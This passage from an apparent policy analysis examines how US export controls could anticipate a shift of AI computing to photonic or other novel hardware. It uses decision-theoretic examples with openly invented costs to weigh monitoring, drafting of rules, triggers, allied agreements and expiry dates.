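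The German company Q.ANT is closest to selling a photonic processor for data centres. In June 2026 it ran a recurrent network and a type of model that generates images on its second-generation chip, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*. In November it used light to replace one attention layer of a large language model, alongside an AMD GPU. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, which reproduces the company's press release, calls this a first. But a Russian news report, *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026), points out that the release gives no comparison of speed or energy use. The demonstration therefore shows that the method works, but gives no reason to prefer it to a GPU.

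Q.ANT has also put its processors in the data centres of IONOS, a cloud provider, where more than 30 engineering teams are developing models for them. According to *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026), energy use fell by a factor of four or five in the company's simulations when its chips worked with ordinary processors. Its chief executive said nobody had yet shown this on real hardware. Q.ANT presents its chip as a way to support GPUs rather than replace them.

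Small demonstrations may not show how much advantage larger machines would have. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of language models on optical hardware, which found that most of the energy saving appears only when the model and the batch of data are large. Converting signals between electricity and light uses a fixed amount of energy, and a small model does too little optical work to make up for it. A photonic machine could therefore look mediocre in every published test and become useful only when someone paid to build a large one.

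For now, much of the investment is going into connecting GPUs. The survey notes that Lightmatter had raised $850 million by October 2025, but that its recent products are overwhelmingly for moving data between chips. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* confirms this and presents photonic computing as a future prospect. PsiQuantum, which develops optical quantum computers, has made a similar move. *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026) describes the company's laboratory switch for linking GPUs, which has eight ports, compared with 136 on Google's existing mirror switches.

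The other kinds of hardware seem less likely to be made outside silicon fabs soon. According to the same survey, IBM's NorthPole, a neuromorphic chip, is up to five times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100 GPU on vision tasks and is moving towards production. But it is an ordinary silicon chip with an unusual design. Analogue in-memory chips often use resistive memory, which manufacturers can make with standard silicon processes, according to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021). These chips' dependence on silicon fabs is clearer than how well they would run a large language model.

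Superconducting chips are also moving towards standard manufacturing. The newsletter fafi25 reports that imec, a Belgian research institute, has found a superconducting material that survives the temperatures of normal chipmaking, so factories could make the circuits on standard 300-millimetre wafers. This would remove one obstacle, but memory may be another. Large AI models need a great deal of it, and according to Fowler, IBM never managed to make large superconducting memories.

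*RTA*, a UK government assessment of future computing, concluded in 2025 that new kinds of computing were unlikely to replace classical computing entirely and more likely to join it in hybrid systems. The 2026 demonstrations fit that forecast. Hybrids also need digital chips, but not always advanced ones. Lightmatter used 12-nanometre control chips, and China's existing machines can already make chips of this kind.

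### From laboratory to volume production

Photonic computing has advanced slowly enough to give observers years of notice. In the founding demonstration, in 2017, a photonic chip recognised spoken vowels, and it took eight more years for one to run the language model BERT. The FinFET, the three-dimensional transistor in most advanced digital chips, took about ten years to go from basic physics to mainstream use.

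The later steps are faster. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review estimates that developing a new chip takes up to two years and costs more than $100 million. Q.ANT launched its second-generation processor in 2025 and plans to sell commercial systems with it about two years later, in the second half of 2027.

If a laboratory showed that a photonic machine could train a large model as cheaply as GPUs can, designing a product might take two years, and customer trials and new production capacity another two or three. The total lag would be four or five years, though only the two-year design estimate is based on any evidence. Technology that needs new materials or large cooling plants could take ten years or more.

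The lag could also be shorter. Q.ANT's chips use a 90-nanometre process, which many fabs already have, so producing a successful design would not require new factories. The company claims it could fill an order for 100,000 processors, though it isn't sure its suppliers could keep up.

A lag of four or five years would give BIS enough time to act, since it took about 13 months to revise its chip entry, but it might not be enough for a control shared with allies. Evans (2019), in *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, estimated that up to four years can pass between identifying a technology and getting other countries to control it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which dozens of countries coordinate their control lists, needs at least a year to change its lists, and the United States then took another 8.5 months on average to adopt the changes. If a rival hid its first two years of progress,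 the remaining two or three would leave time for an American rule but probably not for an allied one.

AI-assisted research could shorten the lag further. SCSP, an American policy group, hopes that AI design tools will make new forms of computing much easier to develop, but this is a goal, not a finding. Such tools should help most with designing chips and adapting software. They can do less to speed up processing wafers, installing equipment and testing whether a chip still works after a year of heavy use. If design took one year instead of two, the lag would fall from four or five years to three or four. Halving the time for every step would cut it to two or two and a half years, leaving BIS little time to spare. The same tools would also improve the digital chips that a new kind of chip must compete with, and the Josephson programme lost partly because silicon kept getting better.

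### What a perfect forecast is worth

To calculate the value of information, let *C*(*a*, *s*) be the cost of action *a* if the true state is *s*, and let *p*(*s*) be the probability of that state. A government that learns nothing has to choose one action for all states, so its lowest expected cost is

*C*₀ = min over *a* of [Σ *p*(*s*) × *C*(*a*, *s*)].

A government with a perfect forecast can choose the best action for each state. Its expected cost is

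*C*₁ = Σ *p*(*s*) × [min over *a* of *C*(*a*, *s*)].

The difference, *C*₀ − *C*₁, is the expected value of perfect information. It is never negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns.

In the running example, the best plan without information is to wait, which costs 5. With a perfect forecast, the government would impose the control, at a cost of 30, only when a shift was coming. Its expected cost would be 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so the forecast is worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Monitoring can't be worth more than that when the chance of a shift is 5%.

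### A monitor that makes mistakes

Real monitoring produces a result *m*, such as a warning or no warning, that is only partly reliable. The government uses Bayes' rule to turn its starting probabilities into new ones, *p*(*s*|*m*), and then chooses the best action for each result. Its expected cost is

*C*₂ = Σ *p*(*m*) × min over *a* of [Σ *p*(*s*|*m*) × *C*(*a*, *s*)],

where the outer sum runs over the possible results. The expected value of imperfect information is *C*₀ − *C*₂.

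Suppose a monitor catches 70% of shifts in time and gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases in which no shift is coming. Both rates are invented, like the costs. The four possible outcomes are these:

| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, warning in time | 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 | 30 | 1.05 |
| Shift, no warning in time | 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 | 100 | 1.50 |
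| No shift, false alarm | 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 | 10 | 0.95 |
| No shift, no warning | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of a warning is 0.035 + 0.095 = 0.13. A warning therefore raises the chance of a shift from 5% to 0.035/0.13, or about 27%, which is well above the 12.5% break-even. The absence of a warning lowers it to 0.015/0.87, or about 1.7%. If the government has a rule ready to issue, it should impose controls after a warning and do nothing otherwise. The expected cost is then 3.5, compared with 5 for waiting, so the monitor is worth 1.5 before subtracting the cost of running it and keeping the rule ready.

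Nearly three-quarters of the warnings are false, yet the monitor is still useful. A false alarm costs 10, while catching a shift in time saves 70. The value of the monitor is

(chance of a shift × share caught × 70) − (chance of no shift × false-alarm rate × 10),

which is 2.45 − 0.95 = 1.5. A false alarm would cost less if the government noticed its mistake and repealed the control. If repeal cut the cost from 10 to 2, the monitor would be worth about 2.3.

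If the burden of 10 stood for $100 million over the decade, the government could spend up to $15 million on monitoring and keeping a rule ready. This conversion is also invented, but it follows from the example that the two together should cost less than 15% of the burden of an unnecessary control.

### When a warning would change nothing

Information has value only if it could change what a government does. A government that would not act on a warning gains nothing from receiving one, however accurate it is.

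To justify acting, a warning must raise the chance of a shift from 5% to at least the break-even of 12.5%. That means raising the odds from 1:19 to 1:7, a factor of 19/7, or about 2.7. The warning must therefore be at least 2.7 times as likely before a shift as when no shift is coming. The monitor in the example passes easily, because its warning is seven times as likely (70% against 10%).

Newspaper headlines would have failed as a warning. The articles about Josephson and optical computing appeared in at least two of the six decades without a shift, a false-alarm rate of 33% or more. Even if headlines caught 70% of real shifts, they would be only about twice as likely before a shift as in a decade without one. A headline would then raise the chance of a shift from 5% to about 10%, and the government should still do nothing.

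The value of a monitor also depends on what the government believed at the start:

| Starting chance of a shift | Best plan without information | Its expected cost | Value of a perfect forecast | Value of the imperfect monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Waiting | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 5% | Waiting | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 12.5% | Either | 12.5 | 8.75 | 5.25 |
| 20% | Broad control now | 14.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
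| 30% | Broad control now | 16.0 | 7.0 | 0 |

If the chance of a shift is 2% or below, a shift remains too unlikely to justify a control even after a warning. The government should impose the control even if the monitor finds nothing when the chance is 30% or above. Monitoring is most valuable near 12.5%, where the decision is hardest. Since the historical record is consistent with both 5% and 12.5%, using the invented figure of 5% may well undervalue monitoring.

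The speed of the government's response affects the monitor's value as much as the monitor's accuracy does. Suppose the government has no draft rule and needs 13 months to write one, and half of the shifts it detects have already spread by the time it finishes. It would act in time on 35% of shifts instead of 70%, and the monitor's value would fall from 1.5 to about 0.3.

Monitoring is also worth little if the control would not work well. If a timely control left 80 units of harm instead of 20, as it might for Chinese-made photonic chips, a perfect forecast would be worth only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The imperfect monitor would be worth nothing, because the control would be justified only above a 50% chance, and a warning raises the chance only to 27%.

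So a government should also find out whether a control would work, but the value of knowing depends on having a monitor. Suppose the government thinks 20 and 80 units of remaining harm are equally likely. At a 5% chance of a shift it would wait in both cases, so learning which is correct is worth nothing without a monitor. With one, it is worth about 0.3, because the government can ignore a warning about hardware it cannot control. A study of whether photonic chips need a scarce laser or material is therefore more useful as part of a monitoring programme than as a separate project.

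Adding more signals of the same quality helps less than one might expect. With two independent monitors like the one in the example, the government should act only when both give a warning, and their joint value would be 1.6, compared with 1.5 for one. If both relied on the same press release, the second would add nothing. A single better monitor, with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, would be worth about 2.7.

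### Signals that could justify a control

Evans advised the Commerce Department to look for worrying capabilities as well as particular technologies. For a hardware shift, the capability is training or running large AI models at a competitive cost without a controlled chip. A team that watched only photonics would miss the same capability in another kind of hardware. Five signals bear on it directly:

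| Signal that would count | Who holds the information | How someone could fake or hide it |
|---|---|---|
| A large AI company places a second big order for its own workloads | Buyer, seller, their auditors | A state or an investor can buy chips to create the appearance of demand, and a buyer can order through affiliates |
| Someone trains a large model fully on the new hardware and reports cost and accuracy | The developer and the data-centre operator | GPUs can do most of the work without the report making this clear, or the developer can keep the run secret |
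| Foundries reserve large capacity for computing chips of the new kind | Foundries and their suppliers of equipment, lasers and materials | A line can make networking parts and computing parts, so either can pass for the other |
| AI developers maintain software for the new hardware and move existing models to it | The public for open-source code, the companies for internal code | A seller can publish tools that nobody uses, and a company can keep a working compiler to itself |
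| An independent test shows a lower total cost than current GPUs | Testing laboratories, cloud providers | The seller can choose a favourable task or leave out the energy for cooling and signal conversion |

A full training run at a competitive cost would be the strongest of these signs, because it is very unlikely unless the hardware works. No photonic, analogue or superconducting chip has come close. A laboratory run would also be an early sign, perhaps four or five years before volume production. But a company that succeeded might keep quiet for good commercial reasons, and a Chinese laboratory might be ordered to. A monitor based only on published runs could therefore have few false alarms and still miss many shifts.

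Customer orders are harder to hide, because large purchases involve suppliers, shippers and accountants. A repeat order matters more than a first order. Companies often buy a few new machines to try them, much as AT&T and Sperry did with their small Josephson projects, and buy more only if the trial goes well. Q.ANT's claim that it could fill an order for 100,000 processors is not evidence of an order, so it should not change the probability much. Orders also give late warning. If chips ship a year after the order, BIS would barely have time to write a rule.

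Foundry capacity is probably the most misleading signal on the list at present. AI companies need photonic parts to link their GPUs, so photonic production would grow quickly even if optical computing failed. A government that counted wafers from China's photonic lines would therefore learn almost nothing about a shift to optical computing unless it knew what the wafers contained. Orders for optical computing units, or for the electronics that convert signals for them, would be more informative than total output.

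Software usually comes earlier. The UK government's *RTA* warned that promising hardware may fail without suitable software, so a lack of software is decent evidence that no shift is near. Available software is weaker evidence that one is coming, because releasing it costs a company very little compared with building a competitive machine. Q.ANT, for example, released an open-source toolkit in September 2026 with a simulator that runs on ordinary processors, a sensible way to attract developers who don't have the chip. A better signal would be a major AI company paying its own engineers to adapt its main models to the chip.

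The first signals could be software and test results, followed by a training run, then orders and capacity. Earlier signals give more time to act but also more false alarms. A government could therefore use them to decide how closely to monitor, and wait for stronger evidence before imposing the control. It may need legal powers to obtain some of that evidence.

The evidence also has to reach officials who can use it. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) describes two ways this fails. Governments set up foresight offices with much publicity and then neglect them, unless other departments come to want their work. And as reports move up through an organisation, staff condense them and leave out how reliable each source was. Popper was writing about national security in general, but both problems would be serious here. An official who reads only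 that "a shift is possible" can't tell whether the evidence was a press release, which should change nothing, or a second order from a large customer, which might justify a control. BIS could reduce the risk by deciding beforehand which results would lead it to act and asking its analysts to report on those.

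## Which preparations would make a later control faster?

A warning is useful only if the government can act before the hardware spreads. BIS took about 13 months to rewrite its control-list entry for chips in 2022 and 2023, even though it already controlled the chips that worried it most. A rule drafted in advance could save much of that time, and US law allows several other shortcuts. All of these options have drawbacks, and some are easier to abandon than they look.

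### Why monitoring and drafting need each other

The monitor in the running example catches 70% of shifts in time and gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where no shift is coming. Suppose a government runs this monitor but has no draft rule, so that only 40% of correct warnings lead to timely control. It then controls 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of shifts in time. Each success saves 70 units, and each false alarm still costs 10, so at a 5% chance of a shift the monitor is worth

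0.05 × 0.28 × 70 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03.

That is almost nothing. If fewer than 39% of correct warnings led to timely control, the government would do better to ignore the monitor.

In this example, a draft rule has no value without a monitor, because a government that acts only when a shift is obvious incurs the full loss of 100 whether or not it has a rule ready. With both, it gains 1.5. A budget office that assessed the two separately would probably reject both.

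The 40% is invented, but there are practical reasons to expect monitoring and drafting to depend on each other. An entry for optical chips needs a speed limit, and choosing a sensible one requires knowing how fast the competitive chips are and at what precision they work, which monitoring can supply. People who have tried to write the entry also know what analysts should look for, such as how much of a hybrid chip's work its digital part does.

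*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a similar choice for companies, which can adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait. The model is theoretical, and Tewari works at a venture capital firm. Greater uncertainty makes both piloting and waiting more attractive, so uncertainty alone is no reason to pilot rather than wait. A pilot beats waiting only if the capability it builds is worth more than it costs. The same test applies to preparing for a later control. However, capability can be worth buying by itself for Tewari's company because the company sees next year's technology at no cost, while a government has to pay to find out what foreign laboratories have built.

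### When preparing is the best plan

Suppose the monitor and the draft together cost 0.5. If *p* is the chance of a shift, the expected cost of preparing is

0.5 + *p* × (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 100) + (1 − *p*) × 0.1 × 10 = 1.5 + 50*p*.

If *p* is the chance of a shift, waiting costs 100*p*, preparing costs 1.5 + 50*p*, and imposing broad control now costs 10 + 20*p*. Waiting and preparing cost the same when *p* is 3%, and preparing and broad control cost the same when *p* is 8.5/30, or about 28%. The government should therefore wait if *p* is below 3%, prepare if it is between 3% and 28%, and impose broad control at once if it is higher.

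| Chance of a shift in ten years | Waiting | Preparing | Broad control now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 10.4 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7.75 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 30.0 | 16.5 | 16.0 |

The range is wide because the preparation package costs only 0.5 units. If it cost 1.5, the range would shrink to between 5% and 25%, and if it cost more than 5.25, preparing would never be the best plan. Even at a cost of 0.5, preparing saves only 1 unit compared with waiting when the probability is 5%, so a fairly small hidden cost could cancel the gain. These figures all depend on invented costs and an invented monitor.

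### The argument of "Radical Optionality"

Winter and Bullock's April 2026 essay is the fullest recent argument for preparing, although it is about AI regulation in general. They assume that AI as important as the agricultural or industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it. They also assume that such a technology, with its military uses, will need some government oversight, and that the capacity for this takes years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later.

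The uncertainty and the long preparation times apply to hardware too. But oversight of new hardware isn't inevitable, because if photonic chips never compete with GPUs, nobody will need to control them. The measures in the essay also differ in how much they would help:

| Measure | Use against a hardware shift |
|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency rules for AI developers | Useful if developers must say which chips they used |
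| Protection for whistleblowers | Some use at American firms, none in a Chinese laboratory |
| Sharing information within government and with allies | Useful, since allies would need the same warning |
| Rules and definitions that agencies can update | Directly useful |
| Government testing of AI models | Little use unless the testers also examine the hardware |
| Protecting model weights and companies' secrets | Some use, if the protection extends to chip designs |
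| Hiring technical staff | Directly useful, since BIS would need people who understand optics |
| Not overriding state AI laws too early | No use, since export control is already federal |

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. That is plausible for hiring staff and for writing a draft that stays inside the government, but less so for publishing a draft control, which threatens the sales of a particular product and could discourage research as the satellite controls did.

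They also think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, but their argument doesn't apply to a hardware shift. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the money a thousand times over. In the running example, a 5% chance of a shift justifies spending at most 1.5 units, because the harm from a shift is large but limited. A shift would change who can get computing power, which matters much less than whether the transition to transformative AI goes well.

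Little criticism of the essay has been published so far. The essay itself raises several objections, including that "giving regulators hammers" might lead them to use their powers too readily. It accepts this risk and relies on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. It also leaves wider emergency powers out of its proposals because a government could use them to punish companies it dislikes. Bullock (2026) restates the argument more briefly. One reader replied that a recent Supreme Court ruling had ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence, which makes it hard for the agency to build an expert staff. BIS never had such independence, so a change of president could always disrupt its preparations.

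### Eight devices

US law already allows most of the necessary preparation. The times in the table are rough judgements because BIS doesn't publish how long it spends on each stage of a rule.

| Device | Legal basis | Time it could save |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting mandate | The Defense Production Act or the export regulations | None in writing the rule, but warnings may come months earlier |
| Drafted control entry | None for an internal draft; the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue it | Perhaps most of the 13 months, if the draft fits |
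| Interim final rule | The 2018 Act, which exempts export controls from the usual duty to take comments first | About two months for comments, plus the time to answer them |
| "Is informed" notice to one firm | Clauses in BIS's rules on how buyers use a product | Weeks or months, until a general rule is ready |
| Clause for adding destinations | Section 742.6 of the export regulations | Most of the time needed to write a new rule |
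| Trigger fixed in advance | The rule that contains it | Part of the argument over whether to act |
| Agreement with allies | Each country's own export law | A year or more between the first country's rule and the last |
| Expiry date | The rule that contains it | Months in undoing a mistaken control |

### Reporting mandates, and one that failed

In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a plan to collect information from the companies with the most powerful AI models and computing clusters (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*). The companies would have reported every quarter and answered follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The plan relied on the Defense Production Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.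 It would have added a section to BIS's rules on industrial surveys, according to Mondaq, so it wasn't an export control.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies also had to report their plans for the next six months. That would have given useful advance notice, but the cluster limit was much too high for regulators to detect a new kind of chip early. Reaching it would take 100,000 of the hypothetical optical accelerators, each doing 1,000 trillion operations a second, or about 1.5 million of the processors that Lightmatter described in 2025.

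The limit for models would have worked better. A company training a model on 10,000 of the hypothetical accelerators would have passed that limit after about four months at full speed. But the reporting duty covered only "U.S. persons", so a Chinese laboratory could have done the same without having to report it.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, four months after BIS made the proposal, and the government then abandoned the plan. Winter and Bullock write that the government had already collected some reports. If so, it must have used existing survey powers, because a proposed rule is not binding.

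The burden on industry does not seem to have been the problem. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent BIS one email every few months. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies affected did not object to the basic idea, though some asked for changes. Some conservatives, however, objected to using the Defense Production Act. The case shows that a light burden isn't enough to protect such a mandate, and a ten-year monitoring programme will have to survive at least two presidential elections. But one case can't show how often such mandates fail.

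Reporting may last longer when companies get something in return. For example, monthly reporting exempts American-headquartered buyers from the November 2026 licence requirement, so exporters who would rather file a report than apply for a licence have a reason to defend the system. The reports include the buyer and its ultimate parent, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review.

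These reports cover chips in 3A090, so they would not show sales of optical accelerators. BIS could ask for similar reports on analogue chips in 3A991.p, the less restrictive entry that already lists them. In a partial precedent from 2023, exporters of certain chips in a "grey zone" below the main limits had to notify BIS before shipping (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). A similar requirement for optical chips would let BIS see who was buying them, with much less burden than a full licensing system. It would still not cover chips that Chinese firms make and sell at home.

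### A control entry with blanks

A draft for analogue chips could start from the paragraph that BIS dropped in 2023. It would define the computing units, how to count an operation, and how to combine the optical and digital parts of a hybrid. BIS would fill in the minimum speed and the multiplier that converts analogue performance into TPP later, once it had evidence of what competitive chips could do. The draft would also need matching changes to the rules for data centres and fabs.

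These preparations directly require a small amount of staff time. Most of that time should go to the counting method, because exporters could not work out the 2022 score. A government laboratory could try the new method on a few real chips and see whether two teams got the same answer.

Drafts also become outdated. The 4A004 entry has named optical computers for about 25 years, yet its definition fits today's hybrid chips badly. But a draft doesn't have to fit every time to be worth preparing. Suppose the chance of a shift is 5%, and the government still acts in time after 40% of correct warnings when the draft is useless. Preparing is then better than waiting as long as the draft fits at least about a third of the time. A yearly review against new products would probably achieve that, and the analysts who run the monitor could do it.

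### Rules that bind before anyone comments

An agency puts an interim final rule into effect first and takes comments afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued both the October 2022 chip controls and the 2023 rewrite this way. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024. Companies could comment until 14 March 2025, after the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) extended the deadline.

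The government can loosen controls just as quickly. When BIS eased its licence reviews for China in January 2026, the change took effect on publication.

Issuing an interim final rule would not reduce the 13 months that BIS needed for the chip entry, because the 2023 rewrite was already issued that way. Nearly all of the delay came before publication, while officials worked out what to write. The remote-access rule was also an interim final rule, and it still came 37 months after BIS first acknowledged the problem. The interim form therefore makes a draft more useful but can't replace one. BIS would also lose part of the advantage if it used the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies, which requires a comment period.

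When BIS issues a rule without prior comment, any mistakes in it become binding immediately. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule immediately disrupts advanced chip designers in some countries, notably Israel, unless BIS has already approved them. The 90-day deadline for existing data centres applies to those supplying a "significant volume" of computing, but A&O Shearman point out that the rule doesn't define the phrase. Having outside engineers and lawyers review a draft might have avoided both problems.

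BIS can move even faster by announcing that an existing rule already covers the case, as it did in November 2026 with its 2023 wording on remote access. According to Holland & Knight, BIS advised companies that had read the wording more narrowly to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these companies' earlier arrangements contestable. BIS could likewise declare that hybrid optical chips have always counted as digital chips, but that would make violators of companies that had shipped them in good faith, and a court might disagree with BIS.

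### Letters to single firms, and clauses that widen a rule

BIS can also require a licence by sending one company a letter, known as an "is informed" notice. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that two of its AI chips, the A100 and the H100, needed a licence for China because of the risk of military use. The general rule came about six weeks later. In October 2023 BIS published new chip limits with a month's notice, which would have allowed a last round of shipments. Within a week, it told Nvidia to apply them to its data-centre chips immediately.

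A letter could stop an American company from selling an optical accelerator to China while BIS finished the general rule. It binds only the company that receives it, so competitors can keep selling until they get letters too. It can't cover hardware outside American jurisdiction. Outsiders may also not know what a letter requires, which is one reason for the dispute over whether Chinese subsidiaries bought Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026. A president could also use letters to punish a particular company, the danger that made Winter and Bullock wary of emergency powers.

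The clause for adding destinations is more public. The Commerce Secretary can add a country to the five in the November 2026 rule after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The clause is too new to have a track record, but adding a country should be fast because the licence terms already exist and only the list of countries changes. Preparing for a hardware shift would require a similar clause for adding kinds of chip.

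Winter and Bullock use SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to illustrate the problem with fixing a definition in statute. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, apparently after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier research, but it was far enough below the threshold to raise doubts about the definition. California would have needed a new law to change the bill's definition, while an agency could have revised a definition of its own.

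Officials may use a power too soon if it is easy to use. In the running example, if having the rule ready raised the rate of false alarms that lead to a control from 10% to just over 20%, preparing would be no better than waiting at a 5% chance of a shift. A clause could reduce this danger by requiring officials to publish the evidence for each addition, and by making additions lapse unless BIS confirmed them through an ordinary rule.

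### Triggers that people ignore or avoid

The November 2026 rule includes something close to the if-then commitments that Winter and Bullock propose. If a foreign data centre starts selling Chinese companies more computing than the limit allows, the licence requirement extends to its installed chips without BIS writing another rule.

Companies adapt to a threshold as soon as they know it. Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Such advice is ordinary, but it shows how quickly a threshold can change what companies build. BIS tried to limit the effect by counting linked data centres together. If the trigger for an optical control were a single order of 10,000 chips, a buyer could place several orders of 9,000 through different affiliates. A trigger based on several signals, including independent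 tests, would be harder to avoid.

Governments also move their own deadlines. One condition in the 3A090 presumption included a date of 13 April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced it with a 31 December date in a rule due for publication four days before the deadline. Just before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to begin, BIS had also announced that it would not enforce the rule. Both decisions may have been sensible, but they show that an agency can change or cancel a commitment shortly before it is due.

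Preparing would still beat waiting at 5% if the government ignored up to two-thirds of warnings, as long as it ignored true and false ones equally often. But it would be more likely to ignore the true ones, because a real shift would come with customers and investors who had a lot to lose from a control.

A fully automatic trigger would solve that problem but would also impose a control after every false alarm. A better trigger would give BIS 30 days either to issue the draft or to explain to Congress why it had not. A reader of Bullock's article called deciding when to use the option "the harder problem", and there seems to be no published trigger for a hardware shift.

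### Secrecy or allied agreement?

Publishing a draft control also alerts foreign buyers, who could stockpile equipment for making photonic chips, as Chinese fabs did with lithography machines. In the running example, preparing keeps its advantage at 5% only if this kind of damage stays below 1 unit, a tenth of the burden of a real control.

BIS could keep the whole draft secret until it takes effect, because it doesn't have to take comments first. But a secret draft gets little testing, and it was exporters who found that BIS had never defined an "operation". BIS could instead publish the counting method and keep the speed limit, the trigger and the list of destinations secret. Engineers could then find errors in the method, while buyers would learn much less about when a control might come and which products it would cover. The method could still reveal that BIS was interested in optical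 chips, so it should cover all analogue chips and appear as a measurement guide instead of a draft control.

Agreeing on a common starting date with allies would avoid a gap like the 15 months between the American and Dutch controls. The United States has also had to catch up with its allies. In 2023 BIS added more chipmaking equipment to its list, which Mondaq describes as an apparent attempt to match recent Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

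In September 2024, when quantum computers were still far from ordinary commercial use, BIS placed controls on them alongside several partners with similar rules. It let exporters ship without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. A similar agreement on photonic equipment could save much of the year or more that allies otherwise spend catching up, but it would take time to negotiate, and each government would want a say in how the equipment is defined.

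Seeking allied agreement makes a draft control harder to keep secret, because each government that joins has officials and companies who may leak it. The best compromise is probably to identify the few countries that make the critical equipment and share the full text only with them. If China can make all the equipment itself, neither secrecy nor allied agreement will prevent a build-up.

### Expiry dates

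An expiry date reduces the loss from a false alarm, so officials can act on weaker evidence, but it doesn't help a government act sooner. If it cut that loss from 10 to 2, preparing would be better than waiting whenever the chance of a shift was above about 1.4%, compared with 3% before.

BIS already has a temporary category for products it wants to control before it settles on a permanent entry. In January 2020 it used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images, and the control took effect at once. A product leaves the category after a year unless BIS extends the control or moves the product to a permanent entry. BIS could add an optical accelerator to this category on the day of a credible warning, which would give it a year to complete its draft.

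The expiry date also gives buyers a reason to wait and sellers a reason to lobby as it approaches. It doesn't guarantee that a mistaken control will end, since BIS extended the control on the satellite-image software when its first year ran out. An expiry date would be more reliable if BIS could renew the control only by publishing new evidence that the hardware was becoming competitive.

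## What if nobody can agree on the probabilities?

In the running example, preparing is the cheapest plan if the chance of a hardware shift is between 3% and 28%. An adviser who thinks the chance is 1% would therefore reject it, and so would one who thinks it is 40%. The history of computing doesn't show who is right, because six decades without a shift are consistent with rates from near zero to 39% per decade. Analysts call this deep uncertainty, which means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values at stake. Minimax regret leaves out the probability of a shift, while robust decision making (RDM) tries many probabilities. The two methods can lead to different plans.

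### The plan with the smallest worst regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. If *C*(*a*, *s*) is the cost of plan *a* in state *s*, the regret of that plan is

*R*(*a*, *s*) = *C*(*a*, *s*) − min over *b* of *C*(*b*, *s*),

where *b* ranges over all the plans available. The analyst finds the largest regret that each plan could produce, then chooses the plan for which it is smallest.

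| Plan | Cost without a shift | Cost in a shift | Regret without a shift | Regret in a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad control now | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Waiting | 0 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Preparing | 1.5 | 51.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |

The figures for preparing average over whether the monitor works. They are the expected cost of preparing, 1.5 + 50*p*, at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, where *p* is the chance of a shift.

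The largest regrets are 10 for broad control now, 21.5 for preparing and 70 for waiting, so under the minimax regret rule the government should impose broad control now. But at a 5% chance of a shift, broad control has an expected cost of 11, compared with 4 for preparing. Broad control has the lowest expected cost only if the chance of a shift is at least 28%, so a government that follows the rule acts as if the chance were at least that high. Officials who think 28% is far too high have good reason to doubt the recommendation, even if they can't agree on a better figure.

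Preparing would be the best option by regret only with a much better monitor. If the monitor catches a share *d* of shifts in time, the regret in a shift is 0.5 for monitoring and drafting plus 70 × (1 − *d*). This is below 10 only if *d* is above about 86%, which would be hard to achieve against a rival that hides its progress.

Minimising the worst regret is a less extreme rule than minimising the worst cost. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, though they agree only in special cases. In the table above, both favour broad control now. But suppose that timely control left 80 units of harm instead of 20, as it might for photonic chips made in China. If a shift occurred, broad control would then cost 90, preparing 93.5 and waiting 100. Broad control would still have the lowest worst cost, but preparing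 now would have the lowest worst regret, at 3.5 compared with 10 for both broad control and waiting.

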